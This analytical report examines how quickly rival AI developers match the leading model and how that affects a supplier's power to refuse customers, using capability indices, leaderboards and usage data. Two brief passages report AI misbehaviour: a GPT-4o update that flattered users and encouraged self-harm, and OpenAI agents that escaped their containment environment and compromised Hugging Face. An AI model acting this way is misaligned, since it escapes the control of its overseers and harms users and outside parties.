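# How quickly rival AI developers match the leading model, and what that does to bargaining power

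## Leading models, their followers and what a supplier can refuse

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. When one releases a model better than any before it, others usually match it within months. The length of that lead matters to investors, customers and anyone who hopes that a developer will refuse to sell certain things. A company that forbids some uses of its model, keeps the model from the general public or stops building stronger ones loses bargaining power once a customer can get an equally good model elsewhere. How much power it loses depends on how close the rivals are, which rivals count as alternatives, and what the customer would lose by switching.

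The *frontier* is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date. The developer of that model is the *leader*, and a developer whose best model is less capable is a *follower*. Anthropic was the leader in early December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of every other public model. The definition counts only released models because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached such scores earlier with models they did not release.

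Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google (the maker of Gemini). Gul also names Meta (the owner of Facebook), Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI as American companies that build their own models. Elon Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, whose AI arm took the name SpaceXAI. Musk has since said it will become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Gul was still using the name xAI in late November.

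In China, many more companies can build strong models. Gul counts dozens, including a phone maker and a food-delivery firm. The ones most often compared with the frontier are Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University; DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund; and the technology group Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

### What a developer controls after release

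Most of the leading American models are *closed*, meaning that customers use an app or send requests to computers run by the developer or a partner, and never hold the model itself. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its answers, so anyone can download and run it. Chinese developers publish weights far more often than the American leaders do, but American companies sometimes do so too. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Amazon published those of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026.

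A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, cap the number of requests, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update of OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that OpenAI could not have done the same with its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and there is no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their copies.

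An open-weight developer still has some weaker tools after publication. A licence can forbid certain uses, and hosting sites can take models down, which stops at least casual users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds hidden identifying marks and monitoring of publicly hosted variants, but concedes that these techniques do not restore the developer's ability to see what people are doing. In practice, the developer's only chance to refuse anything is before publication. After that, nobody can take a downloaded model away from the buyer.

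### Gap, lag and catch-up time

People who say that one company is "four months behind" another may mean any of several things. Suppose Company A leads with a score of 100, Company B has 88 on the same scale, and both gain 3 points a month. The *capability gap*, the difference between their scores on the same date, is 12 points. The *lag*, the time since A had B's current score, is four months at 3 points a month.

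The *catch-up time* is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped improving. Suppose A stops when B is 12 points behind and improving by 3 points a month. B would draw level in four months at that rate, but it will take longer if part of its speed came from A. If B's own research yields 1 point a month, and the other 2 come from learning from A's work and shrink in proportion to the gap, B is still about 3 points short after four months. It draws level after a little more than six and a half months.

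*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is the source of the arithmetic. It models two rival countries, but this part of the mathematics does not depend on their being countries. If the follower's own research adds *a* points a month, and learning from the leader closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month, the catch-up time in months is ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ*. In the invented case, *a* is 1, *G* is 12 and *δ* is one sixth. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan took both numbers as targets from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements. When Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader and keeps the lag at six months, catching up takes only 4.4 months, which is less than the lag. A leader therefore cannot work out from a published lag alone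 how long it could stop before the follower caught up.

A follower's lag also grows while both models stay the same, so it is shortest on the day the follower is released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, scored 337. An Anthropic model had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model appearing.

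### Why closed and open-weight followers raise separate questions

The leading American companies are very close on some measures. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, reported that in March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on Arena, a ranking based on people's votes on models' answers. The leader had about 1,500 points, while Alibaba had 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one capability score, found that open-weight models have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag in cyber capabilities, of six to seven months.

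The gap between rival closed models and the gap between closed and open-weight models should be treated separately, because different people can make use of each. When OpenAI draws level with Anthropic, a ministry that Anthropic has turned down gains a second supplier, but one that also monitors use, forbids certain things and can end the contract. When an open-weight model draws level, everyone gains a model that no company monitors and whose safeguards a user can remove. A US defence agency seeking a replacement will look first at other American companies, so the strength of its bargaining position depends on the gap between closed models. A criminal whom every company would ban has to wait for open weights or steal closed ones, so the near-tie among four American companies hardly matters to him.

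### What a rival's equal model would undo

A *restriction* is a limit that one developer, acting alone, sets on its own model. Lawfare notes that a pause by a single company raises little antitrust concern, because a collusion case requires an agreement between competitors.

The mildest restriction is to supply the model but forbid particular uses. A dispute over such terms led the US Defense Department to replace Anthropic's Claude in 2026. A customer willing to switch can escape the restriction if a rival offers an equally capable model on looser terms, but not if the rival's terms are the same. The relevant capability gap is therefore between the refusing developer and the best supplier that would allow the use, which may be larger than the gap to the nearest rival.

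Other restrictions limit who gets the model at all. In a *restricted release*, the developer gives it only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The exclusion ends when someone else offers an equal model to everybody. The selected organisations still benefit from work they finished before then, such as finding and repairing flaws in their software. Since the leader keeps working during a restricted release and the followers keep learning from the leader, the lag is a fair first guess at how long the head start lasts.

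A developer can also halt development, wholly or in part. OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), after its AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A halt by the leading developer holds the frontier still only until the first rival catches up and takes the lead, so catch-up time is the right measure of the delay. If a rival is already level, the halt does not delay the frontier at all.

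A leader gives up less by slowing down than by stopping. In the invented case, if A slowed from 3 points a month to 2, its lead over B would shrink towards 6 points and stay there. By Gan's reasoning, a leader stays ahead as long as it improves at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone, though a narrower lead means the follower would overtake it sooner if it later stopped.

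### Whether one developer's restraint achieves anything

One view is that a supplier's refusal achieves little, because buyers and misusers go to the next model. Anthropic has applied this argument to itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules from 2023, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy itself, in a passage PC Gamer quotes, says that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. A lone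 pause could therefore leave the world less safe than no pause. This argument suits a company that would rather keep going, but it could still be right.

By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international way of slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the mood as a sense that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

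The same reasoning applies to misuse, where it is called *marginal risk*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By this measure, withholding a model prevents almost nothing if anyone can already download its equal. But the report notes that even if each release adds only a little risk, many releases can add a great deal. A developer that always compares its model with the latest rival may therefore never find a reason to withhold it.

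Others argue that a restriction is worth something even though rivals catch up, partly because catching up takes time. A few months can be enough to repair software or test a safeguard. If Gan is right about how much followers learn from leaders, a leader whose progress halts may also stay ahead for longer than the followers' lag suggests.

Another part of a supplier's bargaining power rests on *switching costs*, the money, time and lost work of replacing one supplier's model with another's. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) treats the competition as a game in which each developer divides its investment among skills such as mathematics and coding. In data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, developers improved most where they trailed, and the top of the ranking grew more crowded, but each developer kept its own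 strengths. A customer who moves to a model with the same overall score may therefore get worse results on the work it bought the first one for.

The last part, the example a supplier sets for its rivals, is the hardest to weigh. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws show that a voluntary practice can spread, but they are weaker evidence that rivals will copy a refusal that costs them sales. The training pauses of summer 2026 don't settle the question either. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused, and Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry credited the petition. But both companies were also dealing with incidents of their own and had called in outside reviewers, so either might have stopped without the other.

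The two claims lead to different expectations. If restraint by one developer achieves little, a customer it refuses should quickly find a willing supplier, switch with little expense or disruption, and end up with looser terms than before. If restraint has real value, switching should take months and disrupt the customer's work, organisations with early access should have benefited from it, and at least some rivals should adopt the same limit even when they could profit from dropping it.

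## Months behind on composite capability scores

Epoch AI bases its four-month estimate for open-weight models on a composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No single test would be enough, because once the best models all score close to 100% on a test, it can't separate them and testers move on to harder ones. As a result, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have hardly any tests in common. The ECI links old tests to new ones by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time.

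### How 41 tests become one score

The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from education, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. If several models do worse on test B than on test A, then B is probably harder, and a model that took only B deserves more credit than one that got the same mark on only A. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 tests in the index, and its *Included benchmarks* lists old general-knowledge quizzes such as TriviaQA alongside recent tests of coding agents such as Terminal-Bench 2.0.

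According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a test is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *α* is the test's slope, which determines how fast the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore much better than WeirdML at separating models near that difficulty, but of little use for models far above or below it.

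The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scored every other model relative to them. When the index was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model can complete, which the evaluator METR calls the model's time horizon. If that still holds, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

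Google DeepMind has a stake in the ranking. It funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that set out the method, and some DeepMind safety researchers helped write the paper, though Epoch runs the index independently.

### Four models within two points

In February and early March 2026, three companies released four models with almost the same score. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for these models from late May, with the 90% interval in brackets, and from 1 September.

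| Model | Developer | Released | Score in May 2026 | Score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February | 155.3 (152.4–163.1) | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February | 155.9 (153.1–164.2) | 156.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February | 156.6 (154.4–164.9) | 154.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 March | 156.1 (153.4–164.0) | 156.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the highest of the four in May and the lowest in September. Epoch refits the index as new tests and results come in, so a model's score can change long after its release. The differences are too small for the order to be meaningful. A customer who had a dispute with one of the three companies that month could have found a model of about the same general ability at either of the others.

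Overlap between intervals is too loose a standard for calling two models equal. In May, the interval for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 was 148.4 to 159.3, which overlaps with the 155.8 to 167.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi. By that standard Kimi was level with the frontier, although almost 8 points separated the two scores. The intervals are wide partly because the models share sources of error. If one test turns out easier than it looked, many models' scores move together and the gap between any two may hardly change.

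### Turning a score into a date

Epoch AI deals with this by comparing models in pairs. It redraws its test results at random, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, and then recalculates every score. It repeats this many times. If an open-weight model beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of the redraws, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. Each day's lag is the number of days since that date, and the published figure is the average over the whole period.

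Kimi K2.6 had a score of 151.6 on its release day, 20 April. That was above GPT-5, at 150, but below Gemini 3 Pro, which had taken the lead on 18 November 2025 with 153.5. GPT-5.2 Pro followed on 11 December with 154.2, and GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February with 155.9. On the scores alone, the last day when the leader was no better than Kimi was 17 November, so Kimi was 154 days behind. But if Kimi beat GPT-5.2 Pro in 8% of the redraws and GPT-5.3 Codex in only 3% (both percentages are invented), the last acceptable date would become 4 February. Allowing for error would then cut the lag to 75 days, about half.

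The allowance matters nearly as much over the whole period. Epoch puts the average lag at four months with the allowance, and at six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the earlier leader.

### Why 8 points can be four months or more than six

A simpler way to convert points into months is to divide the gap by the frontier's rate of progress. Epoch AI found that progress on the index nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, and since then the frontier has gained about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. In early 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 1.25 points a month, that is a lag of 6.4 months.

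That is close to the six months that Epoch's own rule gives without the 5% allowance, so the allowance explains most of the disagreement. The rest may arise because the frontier advances in jumps when companies release models, and a trend line smooths those jumps out. Six months is probably the better single guess at how far behind open-weight models were on this index, and four months is nearer the short end of the range consistent with the scores.

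Converting a gap in points to months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI estimates that they have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that feature had improved by 6 points a year. At that slower pace, an 8-point gap would equal 16 months. Followers can therefore fall further behind in points and still be fewer months behind if the leaders have sped up.

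Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards made the later estimate, which was a month longer, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported it as a slight widening. I don't think that one-month change is reliable enough for a developer to plan around, because Epoch's later revisions to individual models' scores are larger. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had 134.8 points in the October 2025 data and 140.6 in the September 2026 data. That 5.8-point revision is equivalent to more than four months at 1.25 points a month.

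### Lags by developer

The same steady rate gives each developer's lag on a given date, which is the number of months since the trend line passed the developer's best score. A negative lag means that the developer's model was above the trend line when it came out. The first two columns of figures below cover spring 2024 to February 2026. The last column updates them with each developer's best score in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

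| Developer | Shortest lag, in months | Longest lag, in months | Best score by 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (Dec 2024) | 5.7 (Sep 2024) | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) | 157.1 |
| xAI | 1.0 (Jul 2025) | 11.5 (Apr 2025) | 156.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (Feb 2025) | 7.1 (Feb 2025) | 162.5 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (Jan 2025) | 11.9 (Dec 2024) | 155.2 |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (Jul 2025) | 10.0 (Apr 2025) | 156.4 |
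| Mistral | 4.6 (Jul 2024) | 17.8 (Feb 2026) | 142.5 |
| Meta | 5.0 (Jul 2024) | 19.5 (Feb 2026) | 155.2 |

Google and Anthropic each had their shortest and longest lags in the same month. A lag grows by a month for every month without a release, then shrinks in a single day when a new model comes out. Anthropic was 7.1 months behind just before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and 1.2 months behind just after. The longest lags therefore depend as much on the timing of releases as on a laboratory's skill.

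The figures also depend on what counts as a release. xAI's worst figure falls in April 2025, when software developers could first send requests to Grok 3. Epoch's earlier data list the model's publication date as 17 February, which would reduce that figure by almost two months.

Meta and Mistral, a French developer, show that followers do not always catch up. Both were about five months behind in July 2024. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored only 133.0, a level OpenAI had passed the previous September, and Meta released nothing better for a year. Its lag had reached 19.5 months by February 2026. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 152.6, a level the frontier had first passed less than five months before. Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5 the same month, but it scored 142.5, which still left Mistral about 16 months behind.

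By September the scores had spread out from February's near-tie. Anthropic and OpenAI were within a point of each other, and Google was about 5 points behind, though its recent releases had come from its smaller Flash line. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, scored 157.3, level with Google's best model and slightly above the best from xAI and Meta. On this index, then, a customer refused by Anthropic could get an equally capable closed model only from OpenAI, because the other American companies' models were about as capable as Kimi K3.

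### Raschka's count in days

Raschka used a different index and a simpler rule. He chose Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because it keeps models from different years on a common scale, while the tests in the main index change between versions. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score, without allowing for error.

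| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Most of these lags are shorter than the six months that Epoch's scores suggest, partly because they are measured on release day. On 3 December 2026 Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A buyer who will not run a Chinese model therefore has to accept an open-weight model about three months further behind.

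When a lag is measured from the date a closed model first matched an open model's score, tiny differences in score can change it substantially. Raschka found a lag of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In Epoch AI's September data, however, GPT-4o scores 128.80, just below Llama's 128.97. The first closed model to match Llama is therefore Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June, and the lag is 33 days. For DeepSeek-R1, the same rule gives 34 days, where Raschka found 130. Averages over many models and dates are safer than any single lag.

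### Earlier catch-ups

The next table shows how many days passed from a leading model's release until a rival company matched its score, based on Epoch AI's September 2026 data. These are not strictly catch-up times, because the leaders kept working in the meantime.

| Leading model | Released | First rival to match it | Days | Open-weight model that matched it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 | Llama 3.1 405B | 497 |
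| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 220 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | Kimi K2.6 | 256 |

OpenAI made all four leading models, and GPT-4 is the outlier. The first rival to match each of the other three took between three and a half and a little over four months. Open-weight developers took seven or eight months to match o1 and GPT-5, but only four to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model. DeepSeek was the first rival of any kind to match o1-preview, one day ahead of a Google model. The lags for GPT-5 are longer than usual because followers seldom match a leader's score exactly. Kimi K2.6 scored a point above GPT-5, and a slightly weaker model might have matched GPT-5 sooner.

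Individual models now lose the lead quickly. The top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the second-longest stay, by o1, at a little over three months. But a company can keep the lead by replacing its own top model. On the September scores, four successive OpenAI models led for six months, from 11 December 2025 until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, though often by a margin too small for customers to notice.

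### Strengths that a single score hides

Two models with the same score can be good at different things. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber capabilities. A model with a general score of 155 can perform on mathematics tests like one with a general score of 160.

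This averaging may disadvantage some developers more than others. Besides general ability, the benchmark results contain a second pattern that sets Anthropic's models apart, which researchers have nicknamed "Claudiness". An index that keeps only general ability may underrate Claude, and for a customer who relies on those strengths, the gap to the nearest rival would be larger than the scores show.

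The index may overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. Epoch AI points to evidence that they do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public tests. Testers using unpublished tasks have also found longer lags.

A high score does not guarantee that a model can do a customer's job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from 17 November 2026 in which Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

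### Models that nobody can buy yet

Every lag in this section starts from a released model, but laboratories often have better models they haven't released. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which came out in between, scored 3 points below o1, the best model then on sale, and more than 7 points below o3's later score. The released o3 may have differed from the announced version, but DeepSeek was probably further behind OpenAI's best unreleased model than these lags suggest.

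In spring 2026, OpenAI's models made up the entire frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Yet by April, *The Epoch Brief* notes, selected partners of Anthropic were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, built with hundreds of mostly internal tests, but it would help only a little in comparing the companies' models, because *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation, cautions that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

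The lag between public models is still the right measure for a customer looking for another supplier, who can only switch to a model that is for sale. It is a poor guide to how long a leader could pause, because developers may have stronger models they haven't released. The real lead is longer than it looks if the leader is holding one back, and shorter if a follower is. Outsiders usually cannot tell which is holding back more.

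## What leaderboards and usage records show

Raman and colleagues compared models skill by skill rather than by a single composite score. This let them measure how far developers' overall levels have converged and whether each developer's particular strengths have lasted.

### How votes become ratings

The study's ratings come from Arena, formerly LM Arena, where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site names the models only after the vote, and votes by people who already know the names do not count towards the ranking.

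*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Arena ranks AI models using the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that estimates each one's strength from the record of who beat whom. Ranking them by share of votes won would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400)), where A and B are their ratings. Only the difference in ratings matters, so a model 22 points ahead should win 53% of votes, and one 100 points ahead should win 64%.

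Arena votes measure which answer people prefer, which may not be the correct one. A voter who cannot check a proof may choose the one that sounds more confident, and when both answers are right, the choice may depend on tone or layout. Arena adjusts its ratings for style, but the adjusted ratings still measure preference rather than accuracy.

Developers can also adapt their models to Arena. They test unreleased versions there under codenames, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes criticism that this lets them choose among variants privately. Training on more Arena-style conversations can raise a model's score on tests derived from Arena. A difference of a few points between two companies is therefore weak evidence that one has the better model.

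### The field behind the leader

Raman and colleagues assembled Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used the eight of Arena's 28 rating categories that had a continuous record since 2024, including coding, mathematics, creative writing and instruction following. Averaged over those eight categories, the leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, compared with 61% for the 20th and 66% for the 50th.

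Part of that narrowing could come from growth in the number of models, since the 10th-best model in a larger field will usually be closer to the best even if no developer catches up any faster. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, while the number within 200 points grew only 1.4-fold. New entrants alone would probably have raised both counts by similar proportions, so many of the developers must have moved closer to the leader.

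The gap between the top four models has also narrowed. Stanford HAI found them within 25 points of one another in March 2026, whereas the top four a year earlier were spread over about 97 points. The leader's expected share of votes against the fourth-place model therefore fell from 64% to less than 54%.

The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, but was back up to 49 by March 2026. Customers who can use another closed model have therefore gained more from the recent narrowing among closed models than those who need open weights.

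### Larger gains where a developer was behind

To see how the gaps narrow, Raman and colleagues looked at 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. They compared the old and new models in each of the eight categories and fitted the equation

Δθ = η + γ + βg + ε

Here Δθ is the new model's gain in a category, and *g* is how far the old model trailed the best rival in that category just before the change. The term *η* accounts for the developer's usual gain in that category, *γ* accounts for the gain common to all developers in that category and quarter, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest is *β*, which measures how much more a developer improves when it starts further behind.

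The estimate of *β* is 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.12. If a developer is 10 points further behind in coding at one release than at another, its next model should gain 4.8 points more in coding, other things being equal.

The gap does not shrink by 48% with every release, because the rival improves too. Suppose the best rival gains 30 points between a follower's releases, and the follower would gain 20 even if it started level. If the follower also gains 48% of the gap, the gap settles at about 21 points, where this extra gain makes up the missing 10. This kind of catching up can therefore leave a lasting gap, which may differ between categories.

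Chance could produce a positive *β* even if nobody were catching up. If the old model had an unlucky run of votes in coding, its rating would be too low, making both its gap to the best rival and the next model's gain look too large. This is regression to the mean, and the researchers checked for it in two ways.

First, they used Arena's estimates of the error in each rating to subtract the part of the relationship that those errors would create. This lowered the coefficient only from 0.487 to 0.480. They then split 116,257 individual votes randomly into halves and rated the same models on each half. No model had changed between the halves, so any apparent catching up had to come from chance. Over 20 splits, this false effect averaged 0.099, about a fifth of the original estimate. The votes covered only four months and three of the eight categories, but errors in the votes are too small to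 explain most of the result.

Neither check removes another kind of luck. A developer might train a model that really is worse than usual at coding, then do normally well the next time. When Raman and colleagues split the gap into the developer's own weakness and a rival's unusual strength, only the weakness predicted the developer's later gain. That would fit a developer recovering from a disappointing model as well as one that finds progress easier where it is weak. It gives little support to the idea that developers work hardest on whatever their strongest rival does best.

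The study also does not establish that competition causes the narrowing, as the researchers acknowledge. Developers that shared methods and bought similar chips might converge even if none of them followed the leaderboards.

### Level overall but different in use

In the researchers' theory, each developer tries to win as many comparisons as possible. *Diminishing returns* can bring developers to similar levels, because improving at mathematics, for example, costs more for a developer that is already very good at it than for one that is still weak. *Comparative advantage* can keep the models different. If one company has better data for coding and another for writing, each gets more for its money by building on its strength.

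One of their examples has two developers and two skills, say coding and writing. The first developer gets four times as much out of investment in coding as the second, and the second has the same advantage in writing. Under the example's costs, neither gains by spending on its weaker skill. The first developer's model then wins two thirds of the comparisons in coding and loses two thirds in writing, so the two models tie overall. A customer who needs code would still get a much worse product by switching from the first developer to the second.

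Under the theory, developers that are equally good at everything could build identical models. Very different developers can also build similar models, so the theory alone isn't enough to predict what happens in practice.

The researchers took each developer's best model and adjusted its rating in every category for how good the developer is overall and how high ratings in that category usually are. The remainder shows where the developer does better or worse than its overall level would suggest. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of zero in every quarter. For instance, Anthropic was always weaker in English than its overall level implied, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, was always stronger in creative writing. Some of this persistence is automatic, because a developer that keeps the same top model for several quarters also keeps the same strengths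 and weaknesses. Most of the other combinations moved back and forth around zero.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are both relatively strong in instruction following and long requests, while Google's and Meta's are relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics. If overall ratings were equal, a company that uses Anthropic's Claude for long, detailed instructions would probably find OpenAI's model a closer replacement than Google's.

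Models can be level overall and still differ for years, but these differences may not be permanent. The developers' profiles grew more distinct at first and have since become less so. The theory also suggests that the differences could fade, because the conditions that make gaps disappear in the long run make them disappear in every category.

### What customers do with the choice

Ratings show which models people prefer in a blind comparison, but not which ones they pay for. To study paid use, Raman and colleagues analyzed 620 days of records from OpenRouter, where a software company can switch models by changing one line of text. The records measure use in tokens, the fragments of words that AI developers charge for.

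Use has spread across more models and developers. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models grew 2.4-fold and the effective number of developers grew 2.7-fold. The researchers calculated these numbers by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared market shares, so two models with half the market each count as 2, but a 90–10 split counts as only 1.2. *State of AI* (2026) describes the same change among open-weight models. Two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-weight use in late 2024, but a year later no model had more than a quarter.

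*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that use is spread more widely because customers choose different models for different jobs, rather than because they treat models as interchangeable. No model led in every use, and models with similar benchmark scores were often the first choice for different applications.

How quickly customers leave a model also depends on what they use it for. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how long a leading model took to lose half its share of OpenRouter's traffic for each type of use.

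| Use | Share of classified traffic | Weeks until a leading model's share halves |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No measurable decline |

Programmers switch models fastest, and their choice depends most on capability. The translation figure is less reliable because customers were still adopting new models for most of the first year, which hides any later decline.

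Two studies seem to disagree about where those customers go. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell but use of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models barely changed, as if Claude's customers were choosing only among Claude models. Zhang and colleagues followed leading models over their first year and found that newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the share each one lost. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on the assumption about how closely one company's models substitute for each other.

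The two findings are compatible, because customers may upgrade within a family in the weeks after a release and still switch to other companies over a year. Zhang and colleagues also found that the decline happened inside individual applications, so existing customers were replacing the model. The yearly figure is the better guide to customer retention, and it shows that suppliers on OpenRouter mostly can't count on keeping their customers.

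Many customers don't need a model equal to the leading one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites figures for May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23%, although their total use was still growing. The 23% figure leaves out other companies' closed models, and counting tokens gives cheap models more weight than counting revenue would. Even so, a great deal of work has gone to models that are months behind the frontier. The gap between the best models is therefore a poor measure of how easily a customer with undemanding work could leave a supplier.

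But OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. It leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts and consumer apps such as ChatGPT, and its customers have chosen a service that makes switching models easy. Some of its traffic goes through software that picks a model automatically. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to move more slowly, because they have to test a new model in systems they built around the old one.

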